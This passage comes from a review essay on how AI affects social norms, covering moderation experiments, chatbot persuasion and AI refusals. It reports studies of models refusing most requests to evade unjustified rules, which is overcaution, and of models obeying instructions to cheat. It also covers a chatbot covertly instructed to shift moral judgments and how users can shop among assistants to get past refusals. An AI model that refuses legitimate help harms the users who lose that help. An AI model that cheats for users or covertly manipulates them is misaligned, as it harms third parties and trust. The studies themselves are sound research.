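The preference for machines may also affect what people do outside experiments. According to *Robots do not judge* (2022), social media advertisements for an embarrassing health service drew more clicks when they featured a robot instead of a human provider. But *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of research on AI advisers, reports mixed findings on embarrassment.

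When people tell an AI about something they are embarrassed to have done, it might help them put things right without reproaching them, for instance by explaining how to correct a false claim. Someone too ashamed to ask another person for advice might otherwise do nothing.

### Moral judgments two weeks after a conversation

An AI can change what people consider wrong even if it makes them feel little shame. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency on acts the participant had rated above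 5 and for a stricter view of acts rated below 5.

| What the chatbot did | Rating before | Right after | 14–16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Avoided moral topics | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These averages cover the 26 people with results in all three conditions. Among all 47 who returned for the follow-up, arguments for leniency lowered ratings from 7.48 to 6.98, then to 6.81. Teng and colleagues say the effects grew stronger over time, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that the effects lasted about two weeks without further contact.

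The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat them. The control conversations don't fully rule out this explanation for the change, because they covered acts with both high and low ratings, whose movements could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out. Even if they are right, the study had so few participants that the size of the effects remains uncertain.

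People's views on punishment changed less consistently. Their ratings of how much punishment the offenders deserved shifted slightly toward the chatbot's position at first, but overall this shift was gone after two weeks. When Teng and colleagues analyzed each direction of argument separately, they found only a delayed increase in these ratings after the chatbot had argued for a stricter view. A chatbot may thus convince people that an act is wrong without reliably making them more willing to punish it. This could help norms that depend on guilt more than norms that depend on sanctions.

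Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but people can notice it and still like the chatbot. The conversations were also about other people's conduct, so participants gave up nothing by changing their minds. As with admiration for donors, a change of view may last because people have no reason to change back.

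### Accepting AI as an enforcer of existing rules

Bicchieri argues that people feel guilty only about violating expectations they regard as fair. It may therefore matter whether people accept an AI as an enforcer. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) studied this in five experiments in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* In most of them, people read about a company that had put either an AI or a human in charge of making sure it followed ethical rules, even though breaking those rules could increase its profits.

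People generally preferred companies that used AI. In an experiment about athletic shoes, their intention to buy averaged 4.88 out of 7 with an AI in charge and 4.53 with a human executive. In another, about a bank, people rated how appropriate the oversight was and how willing they were to become customers. The combined rating averaged 5.24 with AI and 4.21 with a human. People suspected the AI less of ulterior motives, with average ratings of 3.02 for the AI and 4.36 for the human.

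Nyilasy and colleagues tested this explanation by telling some participants that the AI or human had previously put financial gain above ethics. This lowered people's intention to buy by about the same amount for both, so the AI stayed slightly ahead, although the researchers had expected it to lose its advantage. This may mean people still suspect humans more even when the AI has the same record, or that something other than motives makes AI attractive.

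The final experiment compared enforcing existing rules with deciding what is right. Some of the 302 participants read about a clothing company that needed someone to apply outside labor standards it had adopted, and the others read about one that still had to decide on its standards. Participants rated whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical results on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher numbers favoring the AI. The average was 46.9 for applying standards and 34.5 for deciding on them. Among people who explained their answers, those in the first group more often mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives (35% versus 18%), while those in the second more often wrote that morality needs a human (52% versus 33%).

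Both averages are below 50, so people didn't clearly prefer AI even as an enforcer. They seem to like it better when they judge it separately than when they compare it directly with a person. They judged as customers, and the employees or suppliers the AI supervises might feel differently. The scenarios also favored AI by stressing that people could profit from cheating.

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,505 Americans about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Participants rated how socially appropriate it was to reject each possible offer, and could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer. Overall, they rated a rejection by an AI acting on someone's behalf as no less appropriate than a rejection by a person. The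 researchers had expected the AI's rejections to be rated less appropriate, because they thought people would see AI as a tool without the standing to punish anyone.

The same researchers asked 1,153 people in Britain about an AI that divides £10 on someone's behalf with a recipient who has no say. Participants considered an equal split the most appropriate, whether an AI or a person decided, but they judged selfish splits more harshly when an AI made them. For example, they rated giving the recipient £4 about 0.21 lower, on a scale from −1 to 1, when an AI did it. People may therefore be warier of an AI that sets the terms than of one that rejects unfair terms.

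These experiments suggest that people would accept an AI that enforces rules humans have already agreed on. But they measured only whether people approve of such an enforcer, not whether they would obey it. For example, drivers who consider speed cameras fair may still slow down only where they know there is one.

### Habits that carry over to other people

Conversations with AI might also affect norms that the AI never mentions. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that people carry habits from conversations with AI into conversations with each other, which they call norm leakage. A user can give a chatbot blunt orders without thanking it or apologizing, and it will usually comply just as quickly. Over many conversations, this may teach users that they don't need to be polite. Sycophancy could make the problem worse,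 because users who get used to agreement may get frustrated when a person objects.

The long-term part of this proposal is a hypothesis. The evidence comes mostly from short experiments, several of which Gu and colleagues review. In one set of experiments with 1,261 participants, those who worked with GPT-4 believed their partner was either an AI or a person called Alex. Those who thought it was an AI gave more demanding instructions and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly, by 0.24 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the AI group would judge more harshly than a random person from the other group about 57% of the time.

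Harrell and Traeger (2025) found a similar effect on cooperation in experiments with 4,171 people. Participants who believed they were playing with a bot cooperated less, both in that game and later with a new human partner. The bot's behavior also mattered. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two randomized experiments in which exposure to AI changed how teammates spoke to each other, what they paid attention to and how close they felt.

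In another experiment that Gu and colleagues cite, people whom an AI had treated unfairly became less willing to punish a human who had wronged somebody else. In Axelrod's terms, their vengefulness fell. If this effect lasted, contact with AI could weaken the human sanctions that maintain a norm, even if the AI never encouraged anyone to break it.

The experiments on harsher judgments and on cooperation used people who thought they had dealt with a human as the comparison group. The difference may arise because talking to a person makes people kinder for a while, rather than because AI makes them harsher. Adding a group that had talked to nobody would help separate these explanations.

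Evidence about longer use is thinner. Over four weeks, people who used a chatbot more reported spending less time with other people, but the study had no group that didn't use AI, and lonelier people may simply use it more. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how long the effects last or how large they are in ordinary life. They also say an AI could set a good example by being patient and polite, and they recommend that AI systems respond calmly but firmly to demeaning requests and avoid flattery, but these ideas still need testing.

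### A missing test of AI approval

None of the experiments described here compares approval from AI with approval from peers in a repeated game and then withdraws both. Teng and colleagues measured which effects remained after a conversation, but asked for opinions instead of observing behavior that required a sacrifice. Harrell and Traeger moved people from a bot to a human partner, but studied the effects of cooperating with the bot rather than receiving its approval. Nakagawa and colleagues showed players an on-screen recommendation, but it did not come from an AI or respond to what players did.

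An experiment could test whether cooperation lasts after AI approval stops, using the 30-round public goods game from Strasbourg. For the first 15 rounds, players would receive approval points based on how much they contributed. Some groups would learn that an AI was awarding the points, and others would get them from their fellow players. The points would stop after round 15. Control groups would never receive points but would see a message at that stage announcing a new phase. Their results would show how much of any later cooperation came from the restart.

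Points from an AI would probably influence players less than points from peers. Like the strangers in the experiment by Masclet and colleagues, players would not have to worry that the sender would contribute less in the next round. The AI's points would work only if players cared about its opinion or took it as an impartial guide to what the group expected.

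## What automated removal, warnings and rebukes have done online

Social media platforms are the closest thing to a field test of automated enforcement. Their software checks millions of posts and reacts to those that seem to break a rule, and researchers can then see what the same people post in the following weeks. The main studies used data from 2015 to 2024, and several follow-ups appeared in 2026.

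### Deleting comments on Facebook

In the summer of 2022, Facebook used a program called a classifier to score how likely each comment was to break its rules on violence and incitement. If the score passed one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from readers who kept the default settings. If it passed a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned its author, and repeat offenders also lost the right to post for 24 hours. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used 412 million comments by 1.3 million people in the United States to measure how this affected later behavior.

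The researchers compared comments that scored just above a threshold with those that scored just below it. Comparing all deleted comments with the rest would be misleading, because people who write threats differ in many ways from people who don't. If the threshold is 0.90, a comment scoring 0.901 is hardly different from one scoring 0.899, but Facebook is much more likely to delete the first. If commenters' later behavior changes suddenly at the threshold, the deletion is probably the cause.

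Facebook deleted some comments that scored below the threshold, for instance after users reported them, and left up some that scored above it. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the change in later behavior at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. In an invented example, crossing the threshold raises that chance from 20% to 70%, and later breaches fall by 0.06 per person. One deletion then prevents an average of 0.12 breaches (0.06 / 0.5).

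First-time offenders just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted in the next seven days. Deletion reduced this by 0.12, or about half. It also reduced the number of comments posted by 4.6, from about 13. Over 28 days, deletion still reduced total breaches by an average of 0.19, but it no longer significantly reduced the number of comments posted.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe the effect on rule breaking as long-lasting. But these figures are running totals, and most of the reduction came early, with 0.12 fewer breaches in the first week and only about 0.08 fewer in the next three. At the first week's rate, the total reduction after 28 days would have been 0.47, well above the top of the 95% confidence interval, 0.29. The slowdown may be partly because many people would have calmed down anyway and the longer periods cover fewer users.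 Among repeat offenders, who lost a day of posting, the total reduction grew from 0.11 to 0.28, which suggests a more durable effect, but these estimates are less precise. Facebook's own systems also counted the later breaches, so people who merely learned to word their threats more carefully would seem to have stopped.

In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, Facebook's deletion of a comment also prevented almost one later breach per thread, mostly by people other than its author. These people saw no sign of the deletion, so fear of punishment can't explain the change. They probably broke fewer rules because they had less to get angry about.

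Hiding comments had no detectable effect on anyone. Facebook notified authors when it deleted a comment, but hiding normally happens without notice, and people can't respond to a sanction they don't know about. Deletion also took away more of a comment's audience, so the study can't show whether losing the audience or being notified mattered more.

Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report two trials on the neighborhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. In 2022, a filter reduced people's views of offensive comments by 12%, and from November 2023, a stronger one reduced views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither significantly changed how much offensive content people wrote. Because the trials varied what people saw rather than whose posts Nextdoor hid, they tested whether people behave better when they see fewer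 offensive posts and comments. They did not test how people react when their own posts lose readers. Users in the first trial also averaged only about 0.01 reported comments a month, so that trial could have missed even a drop of a third.

Removal by a bot seems to work at least as well as removal by a human moderator. *Who, Why, and How (2026)* compares how Reddit users responded to each. After a bot removed their content, users were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to comply and 7 to 9 points less likely to withdraw. The paper suggests that people see a bot's decision as a rule applied impersonally, not as a social judgment. But if human moderators handle the harder cases, that may explain part of the difference.

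### Asking people to reconsider a tweet

A warning before people post can leave them free to go ahead. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) tested one for six weeks in early 2021 on 219,052 users of Twitter (now X) who had written an offensive reply. When half of these users tried to send such a reply, they saw a message offering them a chance to review it first. They could edit the reply, delete it or send it unchanged, so the warning only delayed them briefly.

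People sent 69% of these replies unchanged, canceled 9% and revised 22%. In a sample of the revisions, 37% were less offensive than the original. Many of the others changed nothing of substance or replaced letters in a swear word with asterisks. About 17% of prompts therefore led people to cancel or tone down a reply. Over the six weeks, people who received prompts sent an average of 5.8 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.2. They didn't send fewer replies overall.

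The prompts also affected what people wrote later. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer people wrote a second offensive reply that qualified for a prompt, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. They made these choices before seeing the next prompt, but knew one might appear. The experiment ended while Twitter was still showing prompts, so it didn't test whether people would have kept holding back without them. As people saw more prompts, they became more likely to send a reply unchanged, much as the students in Strasbourg may have tired of the recommendation on their screens.

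General appeals may do less than a prompt about a particular message. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) had 4,081 people use an imitation social media feed. On entering, some saw one of seven messages that appealed, for example, to social norms, empathy or reputation. None of the messages significantly reduced engagement with harmful content.

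### Announcing the rules on Reddit

*Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms* (Matias, 2019) tested whether newcomers behave better when they can see the rules. The 2016 experiment covered 2,190 discussions in Reddit's science community over 29 days. Software placed a notice of the rules at the top of some discussions but not others, and the moderators who judged the comments didn't know which discussions had the notice.

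According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the notice listed what was forbidden, such as jokes and abuse, and stated that the community's 1,200 moderators would remove such comments. It was therefore also a threat, and a credible one because moderators were already removing about half of newcomers' comments.

The notice raised the share of newcomers' comments that followed the rules from 52.5% to about 61%. It also increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70%, so moderators may have had more to remove. For every 100 such comments without the notice, they would have removed about 48, compared with about 66 of 170 with it. As Matias points out in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (2016), the experiment can't show whether people changed their behavior or different people chose to comment.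 In live question-and-answer threads, however, the notice cut newcomers' comments by 65.5%, according to an earlier analysis by Matias (2016).

### Rebukes from strangers and from AI

For *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (Munger, 2016), Kevin Munger searched Twitter in 2015 for white men who often used offensive language and had directed an anti-Black slur at someone. He divided 242 of them between a control group and four treatment groups. Each man in the treatment groups received one public reply, from an account Munger controlled, reminding him that such language hurts real people. The account's profile picture was a cartoon of either a white or a Black man, and it had either at most 10 followers or just over 500, which Munger had bought.

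Only the white account with many followers had a significant effect. Compared with the control group, men it rebuked used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day over the first week, 0.16 fewer over the first two weeks and 0.11 fewer over the first month. After two months there was no significant difference. Each figure is an average over the whole period since the rebuke, so the reduction in the second week alone was about 0.06 a day. With around 50 men per group, the experiment was too small to show that the other three accounts were much less effective.

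Among the 84 men who showed their real name or face, rebukes from the Black account with few followers backfired, and the men who received them used the slur more often. Only three of the 242 men accused the accounts of being bots, so most probably believed a person had criticized them. The results therefore fit the idea that criticism works best from someone in the offender's reference network, or at least someone who resembles its members.

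AI can write a different rebuke for every offender. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested this on 2,664 X users who had posted hateful content in June and July 2024. Some users received a reply that the language model Llama 3 tailored to their post, others received a standard reply written by people, and a control group received none. Both kinds of reply either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences, such as damage to the user's reputation. All the replies came from accounts that looked like those of ordinary people.

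The control group posted an average of 9.07 hateful messages in the next two weeks. People who received the standard warning posted about one fewer. The AI-written replies didn't significantly reduce hateful posts, and people who received the AI's warning posted 0.84 more than those who received the standard one. AI appeals to empathy also made people less likely to delete the original post. Bär and colleagues suggest that users may have recognized the tailored replies as AI-written and resented them, but they didn't test this.

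The evidence of harm is weak. The main analysis makes 18 comparisons, of which about one should be statistically significant by chance. Four were, but none of them, including the benefit of the standard warning, would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The safer conclusion is that the tailored replies brought no clear improvement. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech (2026)* is more favorable to tailored replies, but it evaluates their perceived quality rather than what offenders do afterwards.

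Messages from well-known people have had a longer effect. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Fraiberger, 2026) describes a 20-week campaign in Nigeria that sent videos by Nigerian celebrities to X users who had engaged with ethnic hate speech. In a trial with 73,136 participants, the campaign reduced hateful content by 2.5% to 5.5%, and about three-quarters of the reduction remained over the following four months. The longer effect may be due as much to repetition as to the celebrities' status, since Munger's subjects received only one message.

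### What offenders lost and how long the effects lasted

| Reaction | What the offender lost | Change in behavior | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion on Facebook | The comment and, for repeat offenders, a day of posting | About half as many breaches by first-time offenders in the first week | Total still lower after four weeks |
| Prompt on Twitter | A moment | 6.4% fewer offensive replies | Measured only while prompts continued |
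| Posted rules on Reddit | Nothing, unless moderators removed the comment | Compliance up by about 8 percentage points | No measure after the notices ended |
| Rebuke on Twitter | At most a stranger's good opinion | 0.26 fewer slurs a day in the first week, for one of four accounts | No significant effect after two months |
| AI-written reply on X | At most a stranger's good opinion | No clear reduction | Followed for two weeks |

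The largest reduction in the table came where offenders lost the most, as the compliance condition would predict. But the studies cover different offenses, people and platforms, so their results can't be fairly ranked. The comparison within Facebook, where deletion worked and hiding didn't, is better evidence that a noticeable loss matters.

None of the five studies shows what happens when a platform stops enforcing a rule. Facebook's users still faced deletion if they broke the rules again, and Reddit's moderators kept removing comments. How fast the effect of one deletion or rebuke fades may indicate how often a platform has to repeat it, but it doesn't show how a norm decays once everyone learns that nobody will react.

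### From public platforms to private conversations

The Twitter prompt is the most similar of these reactions to an assistant suggesting that a user soften an angry message. It shows that a machine can influence some people just before they act, without any penalty. However, most people go ahead anyway, and the influence weakens with repetition. An assistant might do better because it can offer a politer version straight away.

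Deletion is harder for an AI assistant to copy. Facebook can control who sees a comment, but an assistant can't stop users from posting their own words. Its private criticism also can't keep a public thread calm, because the other people in the thread don't see it.

Who the critic appears to be may matter less when people have asked for an opinion. An AI label didn't significantly weaken the effect of the advice that Cheng and colleagues tested, but Munger's subjects had not asked for advice.

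In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested private criticism more directly. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they invited Reddit users whose toxic comments moderators had removed to talk to a chatbot. Depending on the group, the chatbot told stories, appealed to the community's norms or encouraged self-reflection, among other approaches. About 12% of the people they contacted responded. The 893 participants included a control group who agreed to take part but had no conversation.

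Many participants took the conversation seriously, and some expressed remorse. The researchers found some self-reflection in 21% of conversations and some hostility in another 21%. Yet over the next month, participants who had talked to a chatbot didn't behave significantly better than the control group. Both groups had already had a comment removed, so the experiment measured only what a conversation adds to removal. People with a more hostile history were less likely to have a constructive conversation, so the constructive conversations may have been mainly with people who were unlikely to offend again anyway. We should therefore be cautious about the lasting changes in moral judgments that Teng and colleagues measured, because people can sincerely regret what they did without changing how they behave.

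## What AI refusals enforce and whether they protect a norm

Unlike criticism, a refusal withholds help. In Panchanathan and Boyd's model, withholding help can sustain a wasteful project as well as a useful one. Whether AI refusals are useful therefore depends largely on which rules the systems refuse to help people break.

### Requests to get around bad rules

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested 18 versions of AI models from seven families on 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. In 1,081 of these the rule was "defeated", meaning the user had a good reason to break it, and in the other 209 it was sound. An AI model wrote the requests in the voice of ordinary people dealing with 19 kinds of authority, from governments and employers to families and clubs.

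| Status of the rule | Example from the study's materials | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | A speed limit near a school | 95.8% |
| Defeated: the authority has no right to make it | A flight attendant orders a passenger to delete photos that the airline allows | 67.1% |
| Defeated: the content is indefensible | Residents must sort recycling into five categories, but it all goes to one landfill | about 76% |
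| Defeated: officials apply it unfairly | A city fines one street vendor for having no permit and ignores dozens of others | about 76% |
| Defeated: the user's situation justifies an exception | A hiker crosses private farmland because a flood has washed out the only trail | 77.3% |

Overall, the models refused 75.4% of the requests to evade defeated rules. They were more willing to help people break a bad rule than a sound one, but they usually refused both. A response counted as help only if the user could follow its advice to get around the rule, so sympathy or a suggestion to see a lawyer counted as refusal.

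Rules with indefensible content include those that are arbitrary or obsolete, or that serve no coordinating purpose, such as a pointless workplace ban on wearing red. They also include rules that are immoral, unfair or far too harsh. Pattison and colleagues report one result for the whole category, so it isn't clear whether models defend pointless rules more or less often than cruel ones.

Some of the unfairly applied rules were dead letters, rules that have gone unenforced for so long that people no longer expect anyone to follow them, such as a jaywalking law that a city has ignored for decades. An assistant that refused to help someone break such a rule would bring back a sanction that people had dropped. The study doesn't give a separate refusal rate for these rules either.

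The models differed widely. In the table, "dangerous knowledge" means information that could do serious harm in other settings, such as how to bypass an alarm. About 56% of the requests involving defeated rules required such information.

| Model | Refused, sound rules | Refused, defeated rules | Refused, defeated rules, no dangerous knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 66.5% | 42.0% | 16.7% |
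| Grok-4-fast | 94.7% | 58.9% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96.2% | 60.7% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.2% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 90.0% | 65.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.1% | 66.9% | 49.8% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 96.2% | 67.7% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 72.1% | 57.1% |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 98.1% | 73.2% | 53.2% |
| GLM-5 | 96.7% | 74.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 100.0% | 85.2% | 72.7% |
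| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99.5% | 86.9% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, thinking | 96.7% | 89.2% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.4, base | 99.0% | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 100.0% | 90.3% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, thinking | 99.0% | 90.7% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 99.5% | 91.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, base | 99.5% | 92.3% | 84.1% |

Grok-4 refused least, but it also helped with a third of the requests to evade sound rules. The GPT-5.4 models rarely helped evade either sound or defeated rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most selective, particularly when a request required no dangerous knowledge. Among requests to evade defeated rules that required no dangerous knowledge, the 18 model versions still refused 59.6%, so caution about dangerous information explains only some of the refusals.

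### How blind the refusals are

Pattison and colleagues call a refusal blind if the model declines without regard to whether the rule deserves compliance. Yet the models discussed that question in 57.5% of their responses about defeated rules, compared with 4.5% for sound rules. Responses that defended the rule also counted, so a model that discussed the question didn't necessarily agree with the user. The models discussed it in 56.5% of their refusals, nearly the same share as in their responses overall.

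Whether a model considers a rule's merits seems largely separate from whether it helps someone break the rule. Claude Opus 4.6 considered the merits of a defeated rule about 82% of the time but refused two-thirds of the requests. Grok-4 considered the merits only about 30% of the time and refused fewer than half.

About 70% of the refusals also cited a harm that didn't depend on the rule, such as a physical danger or a legal risk created by the user's plan. Averaged across the models, only about 14% of responses about defeated rules were refusals that neither considered the rule's merits nor cited a separate harm. The true share is probably higher, because GPT-5.4 classified the responses, and two people who checked a sample of 200 found that it had overcounted both discussions of the rule and separate harms. They agreed with it closely on whether a response helped the user.

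The study's design also pushed refusals up. Pattison and colleagues wanted requests that a model might refuse, so the users ask for help evading a rule rather than complaining about it. In one case, a volunteer who leaves water in the desert for refugees wants to disable the GPS tracker on a truck. In another, a landlord has told tenants to report on a Somali family, and one tenant wants to automate false reports that all is well. GPT-5.4 nano declined to help with the false reports but offered lawful ways to handle the landlord. A sensible human adviser might have done the same. The 75.4% figure therefore doesn't measure how often assistants turn away people who have trouble with a bad rule.

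The researchers tried to include only rules that any reasonable person would immediately see as defeated, and two reviewers approved 98% of the 200 cases they checked. But it is hard to judge whether a rule is obsolete. Under the instructions for one automated check, a case about a 1990s ban on satellite dishes is rejected because residents might still dislike the look of a small modern receiver, while a very similar case in which the user has no other way to get internet access is accepted.

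The results show that AI refusals can favor existing rules even when those rules have little justification. They don't show that users then comply, because the study had no users. A user who is refused may follow the rule, find a way around it alone, or ask elsewhere. Pattison and colleagues worry about the last option, because the public forums where people have long shared such advice will stop growing if people take their questions to private chatbots instead. Refusals would then matter more over time, even if assistants didn't refuse more often.

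### Asking another assistant

For now, a user can take a refused request to another assistant. Suppose each assistant refuses 75.4% of requests to evade a defeated rule. If they decide independently, the chance that n assistants all refuse is 0.754ⁿ, but if they all follow the same policy, it stays at 75.4% however many the user tries.

Real assistants fall in between, partly because some requests are harder for all of them. The models refused 88.0% of the requests that called for dangerous knowledge and 59.6% of the others. The middle column below uses these two rates and assumes that refusals are independent only among requests of the same kind.

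| Assistants asked | All refuse, if independent | All refuse, allowing for dangerous knowledge | All refuse, if policies are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 43% | 47% | 75% |
| 5 | 24% | 33% | 75% |

Users can get more requests fulfilled if they know which assistant is the most permissive. The share of requests that every assistant in a group refuses can't exceed the refusal rate of its least strict member. Grok-4 refuses 42% of these requests, so the members of any group that includes it would all refuse at most 42% of them.

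Whether people keep asking also depends on how much effort it takes. Suppose the help is worth $20 and each new attempt takes $1 worth of effort. If assistants decide independently, a user who wants to evade a defeated rule has a 24.6% chance of success each time, so another attempt is worth $4.92 on average and it makes sense to continue. For a sound rule, the chance is 4.2% and an attempt is worth 84 cents, so it makes sense to stop. On these numbers, refusals protect sound rules fairly well and defeated ones poorly, even though most assistants refuse to help evade either. But a user who knows about Grok-4 has a one-in-three chance of getting help to evade a sound rule, which makes that attempt worth about $6.70.

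These figures describe the models at one moment, and developers can change their policies in any update. If competitors all became as strict as GPT-5.4, it would rarely be worth looking for another assistant. People with a good reason to break a rule would then lose the most, because assistants now help them more often than people without one.

### Carrying out dishonest instructions

AI systems increasingly act for users as well as advise them. Before that, anyone who wanted someone else to cheat for them had to find a willing human, and many people refuse. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compares how often people and machines carry out instructions to cheat.

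In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent who would report ten die rolls on their behalf. They earned 1 cent for a reported 1, 2 cents for a 2 and so on, so they earned the most if the agent reported only sixes. Another 975 people acted as agents, and the researchers also gave the instructions to four AI models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. A second experiment used the same approach for reporting income, with a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross.

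Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they lost money by disobeying. The AI models carried out about 95% of these instructions in the die-roll experiment and about 60% in the tax experiment.

The people who disobeyed in effect enforced a norm of honesty by refusing to help. If cheating would earn someone $10, telling a human agent to cheat is worth about $2.50 to $4 on average, because the agent will probably refuse. Telling one of these models to do it is worth $6 to $9.50. A company that replaces its staff with these models could make dishonest orders more profitable even if nobody's values change.

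Köbis and colleagues then tried to make the models refuse by adding one of three messages: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or a flat ban on misreporting die rolls. They placed each message either in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations of message and placement. The other three models kept cheating in most cases unless the flat ban came at the end of the user's request.

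The same combination worked best in the tax experiment. It is also the hardest to use widely, because developers would have to foresee each form of cheating and write a separate ban for it. A general statement of values in the system prompt would be much easier, but it had little effect on the newer models in the die-roll experiment.

An AI system must also be able to recognize a request as wrong in order to refuse it. In two earlier experiments in the same paper, people reported die rolls themselves or left the reporting to a simple program. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who had to tell the program which number to report for each roll. Others only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and about 15% of them chose full accuracy. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague goal spares people the discomfort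 of spelling out what they want. It would also make it harder for an AI system to identify a request it should refuse.

The four AI models are now old, and newer ones differ widely in how often they cheat. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) measured cheating by AI agents working in teams. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while those running on GPT-5.6 Sol always did. Agents running on DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 45% of the time with an honest teammate and 98% of the time with a deviant one. Cheating in a team differs from obeying a dishonest user, but if models vary as much in obedience, someone who wants a dishonest agent can choose a model that will comply.

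### What a refusal tells people about a norm

A refusal might support a norm even when users can get help elsewhere, if it changes what they think of the act. Asking for details before deciding could weaken the norm. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showed 58 people videos of a humanoid robot in a laboratory. Half saw a person tell the robot to knock over a computer, and the robot ask whether it should knock over the left or the right one. The others saw the same exchange about inspecting a computer.

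Participants rated how morally permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, both before and after watching this video. Compared with the other group, those who saw the robot ask which computer to knock over shifted toward finding it permissible by about one standard deviation, a large effect. They also became more likely to think that the robot would consider it permissible. People usually ask for details only if the answer will affect what they do, so the question implied that the robot was willing.

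Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the person's command, rather than the robot's question, might have changed people's views. Participants may also have concluded that the computers weren't important. A follow-up, *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), addresses the first problem by having both groups hear the same command. In it, 80 people watched a person ask the robot to steal a cash box. In one version the robot asked whether to steal the green one or the red one, and in the other it replied that it could not steal either because stealing was forbidden. Those who saw the refusal considered the theft less permissible.

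The follow-up had no group that saw neither reply, so the refusal may have strengthened the norm against stealing, or the question may have weakened it. Both experiments also measured, immediately afterwards, viewers' opinions about what a robot may do. It is unknown whether viewers would themselves behave differently. Still, chatbots often ask for details before they help. One that asks how stern a threatening letter should be might make the threat seem more acceptable, even if it later declines to write the letter.

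A refusal that cites only company policy reveals a limit of the product, not a norm. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 16 models' responses to 200 harmful requests. The models declined 77% of the time.

| Reason given for declining | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| The act is harmful, illegal or wrong | 70% |
| None | 23% |
| The system's own rules or policies | 6% |
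| Lack of ability | 1% |

Most refusals therefore presented the act itself as the problem, as Hanson and colleagues recommended for robots. Some older models did this less often. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical one in 92%. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologized in at most 4%. Across all the models, 55% of refusals offered to help with something else, and 39% went on to provide a safer alternative.

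Li and colleagues did not test how these refusals affect users. They worry that moral language may shame people who are already distressed, since about 40% of refusals about suicide and self-harm described the request as wrong. Moral language could also backfire with rules that don't deserve support, if Bicchieri is right that guilt depends on whether people regard an expectation as fair. A moral reason for obeying an arbitrary rule might persuade users who had no firm view of it, but others might take the assistant's later objections less seriously, even when they are justified. Niszczota and Antoniou found that people were willing to let an AI reject unfair offers, but this doesn't imply that they would accept one that upholds unfair rules.

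When a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, users tend to escalate or stop interacting, according to *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026). It recommends that chatbots acknowledge the user's point of view and suggest a next step, while still withholding unsafe help. A user who stops interacting may have dropped the plan or opened another app, and the developer normally can't tell which.

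## Whether AI can make people think a norm is shared or enforced

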